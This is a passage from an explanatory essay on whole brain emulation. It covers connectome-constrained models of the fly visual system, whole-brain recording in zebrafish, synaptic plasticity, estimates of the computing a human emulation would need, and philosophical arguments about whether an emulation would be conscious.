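Neuromodulators show most clearly that wiring alone doesn't determine behaviour. *Serotonergic modulation of motor subspace dynamics drives a sleep-independent quiescent state* (Qi, Chai and Wen, 2026) reports that serotonin can change the joint activity of neurons that control movement, making an animal inactive without putting it to sleep. A wiring map made just before this change would look the same as one made just after.

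Two neurons are enough to show the general problem. Suppose a map shows neurons A and B, each of which inhibits the other. Both receive the same steady input I, and their firing rates r move towards

r_A = max(0, I − w·r_B),  r_B = max(0, I − w·r_A)

Here w is the strength of the inhibition, and "max" stops a rate from falling below zero. Suppose the input would make either neuron fire 10 spikes per second without inhibition. If w is 0.5, both settle at about 6.7 spikes per second and return to that rate after any brief disturbance.

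If w is 2, the balance is unstable. Whichever neuron gets slightly ahead silences the other and keeps firing at 10 spikes per second, so the pair stores a memory of which one was ahead. If each neuron also fatigues as it fires, the active one eventually slows to below 5 spikes per second and can no longer silence the other. The other then takes over until it fatigues too, and the two alternate rhythmically.

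All three circuits have the same wiring diagram. Counting synapses would help the modeller only if she knew how strongly each synapse of that type inhibits, and she could not infer the tiring from any count because it depends on ion channels. Using synapse counts as strengths caused a similar problem in the fly models of 2026.

Larger networks have many more unknown values. *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) describes realistic models of spiking neurons as "necessarily underconstrained", even when modellers use the best available data on connections. The paper uses basic facts about healthy brain activity to narrow down the possible values. This approach can rule out a model whose neurons stop firing, but healthy activity doesn't show that a model matches a particular person's brain.

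### Predicting what a fly's visual neurons do

The strongest positive result comes from the optic lobe, the part of a fly's brain behind each eye. Its neurons form hundreds of nearly identical columns, each serving a small patch of the visual field. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) pieced together their wiring from several partial maps and repeated it across 721 columns. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

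The researchers did not know the neurons' properties or the strength of a synapse, so they kept the number of unknown values as low as possible. In their model, all neurons of one type share a resting voltage and a speed of response. All connections from one type to another have the same strength per synapse, so ten synapses have twice the effect of five. This left 734 unknown values to estimate. Without the map, there would have been more than a million.

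The team set the 734 unknown numbers by training the model to detect motion. The model's light sensors received video clips, and a small added network estimated from the neurons' activity how each part of the picture was moving. The added network saw the activity at only one instant, so the model fly neurons had to compare earlier and later images. Training adjusted the unknown numbers to reduce errors in the motion estimates. The team used no recordings of neural activity at this stage.

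The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the results with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Many visual neurons respond mainly to brightening or mainly to darkening. The models' median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known, and the version that performed best on the task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors, are sensitive to the direction of motion. Some predictions were wrong, such as the best models' prediction of how a cell type called Tm4 responds to brief flashes.

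Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the model still predicted neurons' preferences for brightening or darkening, but predicted their preferences for direction poorly. It also did poorly when given only a list of which cell types connect, or when the team treated all excitatory neurons as one type and all inhibitory neurons as another. Its success therefore depended on a detailed map, a suitable task and a good classification of cells.

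Even with all three, the wiring did not fully determine how the simulated cells behaved. In some of the trained models, a cell type called T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. Task performance was little help in distinguishing the upward group from the downward group, because their average errors, 5.297 and 5.316, differed by less than half a percent.

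A single measurement could easily identify the better models. When the researchers kept only the models in which T4c preferred upward motion, those models also gave the right responses for two cell types that send signals to T4c. This is encouraging for emulation because it means recording some neurons can correct a model's predictions about others.

The method also benefits from sparse wiring, in which each neuron connects to only a small share of the others. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated each network as an unknown brain, copied its wiring, and trained the copy on the same task. When 10 percent of possible connections existed, the activity of neurons in the copy had a median correlation of 0.85 with the original. At 80 percent, it was only 0.38. When the copy also started from rough estimates of connection strength,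 the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. Real brains are sparsely wired, so this result is one of the better reasons to think that researchers could infer much of a brain's activity from a detailed map.

Several advantages of the fly's optic lobe would not carry over to a human brain. The researchers knew what the circuit was for, whereas nobody can name a single task that would train a model of a patch of human frontal cortex. Training the whole model to behave like Anna would run into the earlier problem that her behaviour contains too little information to determine her brain. The optic lobe also repeats the same circuit hundreds of times, so one good local map describes all of it, but Anna's memories presumably depend on details that do not repeat. The fly model also simulates vision but not learning, and it leaves out electrical junctions and neuromodulators.

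The team could also check its answers against decades of research on fly vision. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) reasoned from the wiring alone that six little-understood cell types in the optic lobe help the fly see shapes, and left experimenters to test the prediction. A human brain map would require an enormous number of such predictions, and researchers could test very few of them in living people.

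### How much of a living brain can researchers record?

By September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously, with each cell distinguishable, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Larval zebrafish came closest, at about 80 percent, followed by the worm at about 50 percent. The largest recordings in mice covered about a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent of the brain.

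The calcium imaging behind these recordings is also usually too slow to catch individual spikes, and even the longest recordings in any species cover less than a hundredth of the animal's life. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recording 100 million neurons, about 0.1 percent of those in a human brain, as a target for the coming decade, but they expect physical limits to cap the number eventually.

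Zebrafish larvae are well suited to brain imaging because they are transparent and their brains are tiny. A newer method, voltage imaging, uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage, so it can follow single spikes. *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast microscope built to apply this method to neurons throughout the fish's brain. The method has come close to recording tens of thousands of neurons at once, though only for short periods.

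Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) turned one calcium recording into a public test of prediction, *ZAPBench*. They held a six-day-old fish's head still for two hours and projected moving patterns around it. Electrodes picked up signals from its tail as it tried to swim, and the patterns moved accordingly, as if the fish were really swimming. A microscope recorded 71,721 neurons about once every 0.9 seconds. A forecasting program sees either four seconds or four minutes of this activity and has to predict the next half minute for every neuron. Its score is its average error:

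error = average of |predicted activity − measured activity|

The researchers compared trained models with two simple methods, one that repeats each neuron's recent average and another that replays its usual response to the pattern being shown. Most of the trained models did better overall. But when given only four seconds of activity and tested on predictions half a minute ahead, the trained models beat the replay method in only 53 of 120 tests. Errors were often larger in the pallium, a region that probably takes part in learning and memory. Brain activity is partly random, so no model could reach zero error, and the lowest possible error is unknown.

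Most of the models worked from a separate activity record for each neuron. Among these, those that could combine records from different neurons showed no clear advantage over those that predicted each neuron from its own past. Another model worked directly on the microscope's video, so it could also use the activity of other neurons. It did best when the models saw only four seconds of activity, but with four minutes it roughly matched the best of the others. Neurons in a brain constantly affect one another, so a forecast that ignores those effects can't be an emulation, however low its error. Later progress on the test doesn't change this. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), an AI system wrote and revised its own forecasting programs, and the best of them beat every earlier model except at predicting a single frame ahead.

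### Activity and wiring from the same fish

In 1979, Francis Crick said it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* (Chen, 2026) cites this remark and describes an attempt to get much the same data for the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. Chen's team filmed the fish's brain activity during several tasks, then sliced the brain and imaged the slices with an electron microscope. They could match activity to wiring for most of its neurons. Google Research, which took part, says nobody had previously combined a detailed map with recordings from a significant fraction of the same brain.

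*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), written by two of the data set's creators at Google, mentions the release of a preliminary version of the data set, called Fish Fire&Wire. According to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* page, the map contains about 140,000 neurons and will take about 35 person-years to correct. The fish appears to be the one in ZAPBench. If so, the recording covered only about half of its neurons, and the usual figure of 80 percent may refer to brain volume instead.

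With both kinds of data, researchers can now test how much the wiring improves predictions of a vertebrate's brain activity. Published results may take a while, because researchers given early access must agree not to submit papers or preprints before December 2027.

Even with a complete recording and a complete map, researchers would need to stimulate neurons and measure the effects. Zanichelli and colleagues call the result an effectome, a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests that the task might be manageable in flies. In its model of the fly brain, activity breaks down into many small circuits that hardly affect neurons outside them, so experimenters might be able to study one circuit at a time. The paper acknowledges that only real stimulation can show whether the fly's brain works this way. That test matters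 because, in the worm, measured signals differed from the predictions of even a well-fitted wiring model.

### How synapses change

A lasting emulation needs the rules by which activity changes the brain, as well as a model of how the brain works at one moment. Those rules are harder to measure when the changes are slower.

| Timescale | What changes | State of current models |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Voltages rise and fall, and neurons fire | Well-tested equations, if the modeller knows the right values |
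| Tenths of a second to seconds | Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use | Simple equations that fit laboratory recordings |
| Minutes to hours | Synapses gain or lose receptors, and cells make new proteins | Rules that fit particular experiments but may fail in natural conditions |
| Days to weeks | Synapses appear, grow, shrink and disappear | Little that predicts which synapses will change |

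The brief changes in synaptic strength are fairly simple. Suppose each spike releases 40 percent of the transmitter a synapse has ready. If three spikes arrive before the synapse can refill, they release 40, 24 and 14.4 percent of the original supply, so the last spike has 36 percent of the effect of the first. A model with frozen synapses would give all three the same effect.

For slower changes, a common rule for a synapse whose sending neuron fires just before the receiving one is

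Δw = A × e^(−Δt/τ)

The change in strength, Δw, is largest when the two spikes are close together and shrinks as the gap Δt between them grows. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 20 milliseconds produces 37 percent of the maximum change A. Both A and τ vary between types of neuron and with the synapse's position on the branch, and dopamine can alter them or even reverse the direction of the change. Modellers usually take their values from experiments on brain slices or cells in a dish, where experimenters choose the timing of the spikes, whereas in a living brain thousands of irregular inputs arrive at once.

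A map can't supply these values, because it shows each synapse at only one moment. To see how experience changes a synapse, researchers have to observe it before and after. They can follow some synapses near the surface of a living mouse's brain for weeks with a microscope, but the methods that reveal a synapse's molecules in detail require dead tissue.

A frozen-synapse model of Anna, which leaves out plasticity entirely, might respond to a question much as she would. It could keep the question in mind only through continuing neural activity, so it would soon lose track of a long conversation. If someone told it on Monday that her father had died, it might be shocked, but on Tuesday it would ask how he was. By then the real Anna would have begun to grieve and changed her plans. The model would keep resembling Anna as she was when scanned, which is different from remaining the same person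 over time.

Frozen synapses would also make the model harder to keep stable. Living neurons adjust their synapses and their own excitability when they fire too much or too little. Without these adjustments, a model could not recover if a small error gradually pushed its activity towards silence or a seizure.

Adding the wrong learning rules could be worse than adding none, at least over longer periods. A frozen copy forgets new experiences but doesn't gradually change, whereas a copy that learns by slightly wrong rules might permanently acquire habits and fears that Anna never would. Her friends might find it recognisable but changed, as people sometimes are after years on a powerful drug.

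### What the rules might cost to measure

One way to find the rules would be to grow neurons of a known type in dishes, stimulate each in a chosen way, chemically fix it after a set time, and image its molecules. Fixing kills the neuron, so each one can be measured at only one point in time. By a rough estimate, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, including equipment. The neurons would need one to three months to mature before each round.

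These figures are guesses, mainly because nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. If researchers tested each of 3,000 types of neuron with 100 patterns of input, in 10 chemical conditions, at 10 points in time, they would need 30 million measurements, costing perhaps $2 billion to $3 billion, before repeating any experiment. Neurons in a dish also may not change as they would in a brain.

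Researchers would not have to repeat all the work for every person, because people share most of the mechanisms of learning. They could measure the general rules once, then adjust them for differences in a person's genes. This would take much less work than starting again, although they would also need to test each adjustment.

Researchers have made some progress with real circuits. Januszewski and Jain describe a study of the elephantnose fish, led by Columbia University, that combined a wiring diagram of part of the hindbrain with other data to explain how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. They call this the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain, though they are not neutral, since their group helped make the map. The study is a good sign that maps can contribute to research on learning, but the researchers also needed other data, and they modelled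 only one specialised circuit.

### How much detail does a mind depend on?

People who think much of this detail is dispensable can point to some operations on the aorta, in which surgeons cool the patient to about 18 °C and stop the circulation. Electrodes on the scalp then detect no brain activity, often for about half an hour. Patients usually wake with their old memories and personality, so something more lasting than continuing electrical activity must store them. Most neuroscientists surveyed on the question think it is mainly the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections.

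Patients also typically recover well after surgeons remove or disconnect half the brain, although many are left with weakness on one side of the body. If a mind can withstand that, losing a few synapses during a scan or rounding off the strengths of the rest might do little harm.

Others point out that small changes can alter a mind without damaging any connections. About one gram of alcohol per litre of blood makes most people visibly drunk. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, calm people and make it harder for them to form new memories. Antidepressants can alter mood for months. In fragile X syndrome, a fault in one gene stops cells from making a protein that helps control change at synapses, which often causes a serious learning disability.

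The evidence on both sides is weaker than it seems. Cooling stops electrical activity but leaves receptors, ion channels and other proteins in place, so the patients' recovery doesn't show that a map without those molecules would be enough. Surgery on half the brain leaves the other half with the right molecules at every synapse, whereas a faulty emulation might have the wrong values everywhere, and its behaviour might resemble drunkenness more than the effects of an injury.

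The effects of drugs don't show that an emulation must simulate every molecule. Benzodiazepines make certain inhibitory receptors respond more strongly. A fairly simple model could represent much of this by increasing one number, the strength of the synapses that use those receptors, though it would need the correct number for each kind of cell. And not every molecular difference has a large effect. Researchers once thought that a common variant of the gene COMT, which affects the breakdown of dopamine, influenced thinking considerably, but later studies found little or no effect.

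The evidence for leaving out detail is therefore strongest for memories already stored, and the evidence for needing it is strongest for mood and new learning. An emulation that only had to talk for ten minutes might manage with average values for each cell type, provided the map captured Anna's own connections and their strengths. One that had to keep learning for years would probably need much more of the chemistry, or at least rules that accurately summarise it.

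Zanichelli and colleagues propose to settle the question by experiment. Researchers would collect wiring, molecules and activity from the same small animals to find out which details a model needs before anyone spends heavily on mammals. The zebrafish work is moving in this direction. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection of the larval zebrafish brain* (2025) describes a second fish, with more than 180,000 cell bodies and 30 million synapses. Over 40,000 of its neurons have molecular labels that distinguish excitatory cells from inhibitory ones. *Whole-Brain Co-Mapping of Gene Expression and Neuronal Activity at Cellular Resolution* (Legorreta, Fleishman, Hesselink and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of gene activity and neural activity together in behaving fish.

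Researchers could use such data to build a model from wiring alone, then add transmitters, receptors and neuromodulators one at a time. Any detail that made the model better at predicting how the fish's brain responds to stimulation would be worth measuring in larger animals. A detail that made no difference might still matter for memory, because a week-old larva has had little time to learn. Janelia is now preparing to work on *Danionella*, a fish that stays transparent as an adult and has about three times as many neurons as a fruit fly, according to Texas Public Radio's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science* (2026). Adult fish have social lives and have had longer to form memories, so a model of one would better test which details memory needs.

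## How much computing would a human emulation need?

A human emulation with moderately detailed neurons would probably need tens of thousands of current AI chips, which some AI data centres already have. It would need them more for their memory than for their speed, because the computer has to keep track of some 170 trillion synapses. The requirement could be much higher, since nobody knows how much detail an emulation must include.

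The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, the number of additions or multiplications a machine performs each second. A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their estimates as 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a model with ion channels and currents, and 10²⁵ for one that includes the brain's chemistry.

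Zanichelli and colleagues narrow this down by working out two cases. The simple case uses point neurons and synapses of fixed strength. The detailed case uses neurons with five compartments and ion channels, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Both leave out neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and lasting plasticity.

### From synapses to FLOP/s

The calculation is

FLOP/s = updates per second × (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse)

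Both cases update everything each 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per second. The table uses 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses.

| | Point neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per neuron update | 4 | 345 |
| Operations per synapse update | 4 | 8 |
| FLOP/s for all neurons | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| FLOP/s for all synapses | 6.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total | 6.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

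*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* took the detailed figures from the data behind the 2025 report. In the simple case, the neuron figure is the top of the report's range for point neurons. The four operations per synapse are an assumption, based on a current whose rise and fade take two numbers to track.

Synapses account for 98 percent of the computing in the detailed case, so the number of synapses matters more than the choice of neuron model. The detailed case would need about 8 exaFLOP/s with 100 trillion synapses and about 80 exaFLOP/s with 1,000 trillion.

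The neuron model would matter much more if five compartments per neuron weren't enough. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a highly detailed model might need hundreds. If each compartment took the same amount of computing, using 500 per neuron would raise the neurons' share to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, twice as much as all the synapses.

The report's mouse estimate doesn't quite scale up to its human estimate of 14 exaFLOP/s. On their website, Zanichelli and colleagues give 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for a mouse brain of 70 million neurons. A human brain has about 1,230 times as many neurons, which would mean 6 to 12 exaFLOP/s. The difference seems to come from the number of synapses per neuron. At eight operations per update, 10 petaFLOP/s is enough for 125 billion synapses, or about 1,800 per mouse neuron, whereas the human calculation uses nearly 2,000.

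The mouse figure may be too low. The same website lists about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre of mouse brain. At that density, the whole brain would have more than 200 billion synapses, and emulating it would need about 17 petaFLOP/s. But the density was measured in the cortex, and other regions may differ.

### How many chips?

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs 67 trillion ordinary operations per second. On speed alone, the detailed case would need

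1.4 × 10¹⁹ / 6.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 200,000 chips

An H100 has special circuits for multiplying large, full tables of numbers, which make it many times faster at running AI. These circuits are little help in emulating a brain, because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. Zanichelli and colleagues thought a human emulation would be within reach of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which they credited with over 100 exaFLOP/s. That figure includes the special circuits, and without them Colossus would reach about 6.7 exaFLOP/s, less than half of what the detailed case needs.

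Moving the data would be harder still. Each synapse in the detailed case takes about 16 bytes, so reading all of them 10,000 times per second means moving 27 exabytes (27 million terabytes) every second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes per second from its memory, so this would take 9 million chips. The essay's estimate is 400,000 to 1 million, which assumes that the chips can avoid most of this reading by reusing data they already hold.

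But nearly all of this work is unnecessary. A neuron that fires once per second sends a spike in only one of every 10,000 updates. Between spikes, the values at its synapses fade along a known curve. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how far its values have faded. This takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 per second for constant updating. The neurons still need regular updates, so the total falls by less, to about 0.3 exaFLOP/s. The essay's estimate is an overall saving of 10 to 50 times, after allowing for losses in practice.

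Event-driven programs don't save memory, because the computer has to store a synapse even when it is idle. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes. Lasting plasticity would roughly double this, since each synapse would need a record of its recent activity, while storing some values less precisely would bring it down again. The essay arrives at 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so

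3 petabytes / 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips
5 petabytes / 80 gigabytes = 62,500 chips

The essay's range is lower, at 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Its upper end is close to this calculation, but its lower end requires shrinking the data to about 1 petabyte by deleting the weakest synapses, perhaps most of them. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after such deletion. Deleting synapses would be especially risky in a copy of a particular person, whose memories may depend on some of them. About 40,000 to 60,000 chips is therefore a safer estimate.

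Machines of this size exist. Colossus has 8 petabytes of fast memory by the same calculation, and El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4. The essay cites a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so one emulation would use 0.1 to 0.15 percent of them. The Allen Institute similarly expects a human emulation to need roughly an entire data centre.

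Memory would be the limit even for a much cruder model. In the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, a spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's input. A human version would need about 4 petaFLOP/s if each neuron spiked once per second, which 60 H100 chips could supply. But storing the strength and destination of every synapse in 6 bytes would take about a petabyte, the memory of nearly 13,000 H100s.

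The chips also have to send spikes to one another. If every synapse received one spike per second from another chip, and each message took 8 bytes, each chip in a cluster of 40,000 would have to receive about 34 gigabytes per second. Most connections in a brain are local, so placing neighbouring neurons on the same chip would reduce this traffic considerably. The essay still calls the traffic the biggest unknown in its estimate, because published tests of event-driven programs on such chips used only one chip at a time.

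Faster chips won't necessarily solve these problems. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak computing speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, computing becomes 243 times faster over ten years, memory about 10 times and connections about 5 times.

These estimates cover only running a finished model. Researchers would first have to adjust its unknown values until it behaved like the brain, which could mean running it many times. Zanichelli and colleagues don't estimate how much computing this would take because it depends too much on the model and the data.

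### Speed, power and cost

An emulation on this hardware would probably think at about human speed. All the chips have to finish one 0.1-millisecond step before any of them can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each would handle 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds per step for the neurons alone. Running ten times faster than real time would be impossible because it would allow only 10 microseconds per step. The practical limit, according to the essay, is five times real time.

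The limit may be somewhat higher. A spike takes time to travel between neurons (1.8 milliseconds in the fly model), so the chips might not have to exchange spikes at every step. A larger cluster would also leave fewer neurons per chip. But no simulation of a whole human brain has come close to real time.

The brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 chip can draw 700 watts, so 40,000 to 60,000 of them could draw 28 to 42 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. That is roughly 1.4 to 2.1 million times as much power as the brain uses. At the essay's price of $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost $80,000 to $120,000 per hour, or about $0.7 billion to $1 billion per year. By comparison, the essay puts the cost of an experienced professional at about $200 per hour.

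Neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate networks of spiking neurons, could reduce the power needed because they compute only when signals arrive and keep memory close to the circuits that use it. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest, can hold 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these machines to match the number of neurons in a human brain, and about 1,300 to match the number of synapses.

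Senk (2026) reviews such hardware's progress on a standard test, which is to simulate a small patch of cortex with about 77,000 point neurons. Within a few years, several kinds of computer ran the simulation faster than real time and used much less energy than before. The test measures energy per synaptic event, meaning one spike arriving at one synapse. If each neuron spikes once per second, the human brain's total energy use works out to about 0.12 trillionths of a joule per event. The cluster of 40,000 H100s would use about 0.16 millionths of a joule per event.

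### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain.

| Simulation | Neurons | Neuron model | Source of the wiring | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain Project, rat cortex | 4.2 million | Many compartments | Rules based on the shapes of neurons | Slower than real time |
| Mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, 2025 | About 9 million | Many compartments | Rules based on data about cell types and connected regions | About 1/32 of real time |
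| Fudan University, human brain, 2024 | 86 billion | Point neurons | Rules based on brain scans | About 1/120 of real time |

The Swiss Blue Brain Project, which fell far short of its founder's early promises about the human brain, built the most detailed of these models. The model covers 36 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex and has 14.2 billion synapses. No wiring map of that tissue existed, so the software placed 60 types of neuron at realistic densities and connected them where their branches came close together. It then removed connections until the density of those remaining matched measurements. The researchers used data from mice and adult rats where they had none from young rats.

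The Blue Brain model has reproduced several laboratory experiments, including the cortex's response to moving a whisker. But as with the worm models, matching experimental results doesn't show that the mechanism is right. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's criticism that the model's wiring is realistic only in a statistical sense.

The Fudan simulation, which Lu, Du and colleagues described in 2024, is the only one with as many neurons as a human brain. It ran on about 14,000 chips and took two minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. It was this slow even though it had only about 48 trillion synapses, less than 30 percent of the 170 trillion assumed above, and its neurons were much simpler than the five-compartment kind. The estimates for 40,000 chips may therefore be too optimistic.

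None of the three meets the minimum for an emulation, because none uses a measured connectome. If the Fudan team applied the same wiring rules with different random numbers, the new network would have the same overall statistics but different connections. Both networks would fit the brain scans about equally well, and neither would be a copy of the scanned person's brain. Running such a network is still a useful test of hardware and software, because the computing time doesn't depend on whether the connections are correct.

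### Performing the brain's tasks or copying its workings

A much lower figure, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, often appears in discussions of AI and the brain. It comes from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. This equals about 15 H100s running at 67 trillion operations per second each, or 1/14,000 of what the detailed emulation needs without event-driven software.

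Carlsmith distinguished his question from asking for the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s, which he compares in Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes* to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. An engineer can work out how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that carries the same traffic, but that number isn't a description of how the steel bridge works. Similarly, Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to match the brain's performance on tasks, whereas an emulation would have to reproduce how the brain works.

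AI now provides more direct evidence than was available in 2020. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* assumes that one copy of a leading model runs on 8 to 16 H100s, and such models outperform most people at some demanding mental tasks. This makes it more plausible that performing the brain's tasks takes far less computing than copying its workings. This evidence doesn't confirm Carlsmith's figure, because AI still lacks some human abilities and uses the chips' special circuits, which are not included in the 67 trillion figure.

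Once an emulation exists, a smaller network could be trained to reproduce its responses using less computing, a method called distillation. According to the essay, this would probably work reasonably well for the next few seconds of behaviour, but probably wouldn't capture how a person's thoughts and beliefs change over months or years. The full emulation might have to run for months or years to produce the training data for that. Even then, the smaller network would only simulate Anna, not emulate her, although its training data came from an emulation.

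## Would a working emulation have a mind, and would it be the same person?

No known test could settle either question. If experience depends only on how the parts of a brain affect one another, a good enough emulation would be conscious. Several serious theories deny this, and according to one, an ordinary computer running an exact model of a brain would lack the brain's experiences. An emulation could be conscious without being the person whose brain it copies.

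By the usual definition, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be it. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, but not a stone. Even if an emulation of Anna got the top grade on every row of the 2025 scales, people could still disagree about whether it was complete, because a critic could accept every grade and doubt that the emulation feels anything.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

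In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) gives the best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious. He defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input, but not what the parts are made of. Chalmers thinks that describing a brain at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

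He assumes the opposite of his conclusion and looks for an unacceptable result. With Anna as the subject, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a silicon brain with exactly the same functional organisation as Anna's has no experiences at all.
2. Surgeons could turn Anna's brain into that one step by step, each time replacing a neuron with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. Her behaviour would stay the same throughout.
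3. Somewhere along the way, her experiences would have to disappear, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If they disappeared suddenly, one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, would make the difference between a rich mental life and none. No known law of nature works so abruptly.
5. If they faded, there would be a stage at which Anna saw pale pink and sincerely insisted that she saw bright red. She would be wrong about nearly everything she felt, although she was awake, attentive and reasoning well.
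6. Both results are very implausible, so the silicon brain probably has experiences after all.

By this argument, the silicon brain has some experiences, but they may differ from Anna's. Suppose it saw blue where she sees red. If surgeons replaced a tenth of her brain at a time, at least one of the ten steps would have to change the colour by enough to notice. They could install the silicon version of the tenth replaced in that step beside the original, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch would change how the apple on her desk looked to her, yet she would notice nothing, because the processes that lead her to notice things work the same way in both positions. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than her experience gradually fading.

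Most of the dispute concerns whether a rational person could be so wrong about her own experience. Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Anna's isn't. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks introspection could miss a real change, in which case the switch proves nothing. Also, the evidence that people judge their own experiences correctly comes only from people with ordinary brains, so extending it to a half-silicon brain assumes part of what the argument is meant to show. Chalmers claims only to have made the alternatives look implausible.

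The argument also covers less than it may seem to. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle would still hold if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the necessary organisation. And replacing each neuron with a chip is very different from simulating the neurons on a cluster of 40,000 processors, each working through about two million of them. Chalmers extends the argument to such systems by imagining tiny people in place of the chips. They gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of every neuron's state, until one of them does all the work. He argues that the organisation survives in the records, so the experience does too. Someone who accepted that the chips preserve experience could reasonably reject this step, because the parts no longer act on one another directly.

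No real emulation would match its original perfectly, either. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, deal with this by adding an assumption:

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation

If the constant L is small, an emulation with slightly wrong synapses has slightly different experiences. The formula gives a condition for an approximate copy to be good enough, but nobody knows how to measure L to check whether that condition holds.

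### Searle's water pipes

The philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program is never enough to produce a mind. In his "Chinese Room" thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to answer written Chinese questions perfectly, but he doesn't understand his answers. Searle applied the same reasoning to a program that copies a Chinese speaker's brain synapse by synapse. He imagined a man simulating the brain with water pipes, opening and closing a valve for each synapse, and thought it absurd that the man and his pipes would understand Chinese. He saw no reason to expect a computer model of a mind to produce a real one, just as a computer model of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

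The pipes reproduce the brain's internal steps as well as its answers, so distinguishing emulation from simulation doesn't answer him. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) gives a better reply by separating properties that depend on material from those that depend only on organisation. A simulated computer is still a computer, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. The storm comparison works only if consciousness depends on material, as wetness does. The replacement argument is a reason to think it doesn't, so this reply is exactly as strong as that argument. Billions of neurons do produce experience, although it is as hard to see how they could as it is to see how the pipes could.

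Kanai and Ma agree with Searle that symbols alone are not enough, but point out that "simulation" describes how people interpret a machine, and the same machine may also physically implement the brain's organisation. A film of Anna's brain would fail their test because nothing in it would change if someone disturbed one of the neurons. A file containing her connectome would fail because nothing happens in it. A running emulation could pass if its internal states actually affected one another as hers do.

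Searle allowed that materials other than neurons might produce a mind if they had the same causal powers as a brain, and he considered this an empirical question. But he didn't specify those powers in enough detail for anyone to check a machine for them.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more precise reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious. According to the theory, a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a unified whole, beyond what they do separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this extent. Applying the theory to a computer therefore means analysing its transistors and wires, not the neurons that its software represents.

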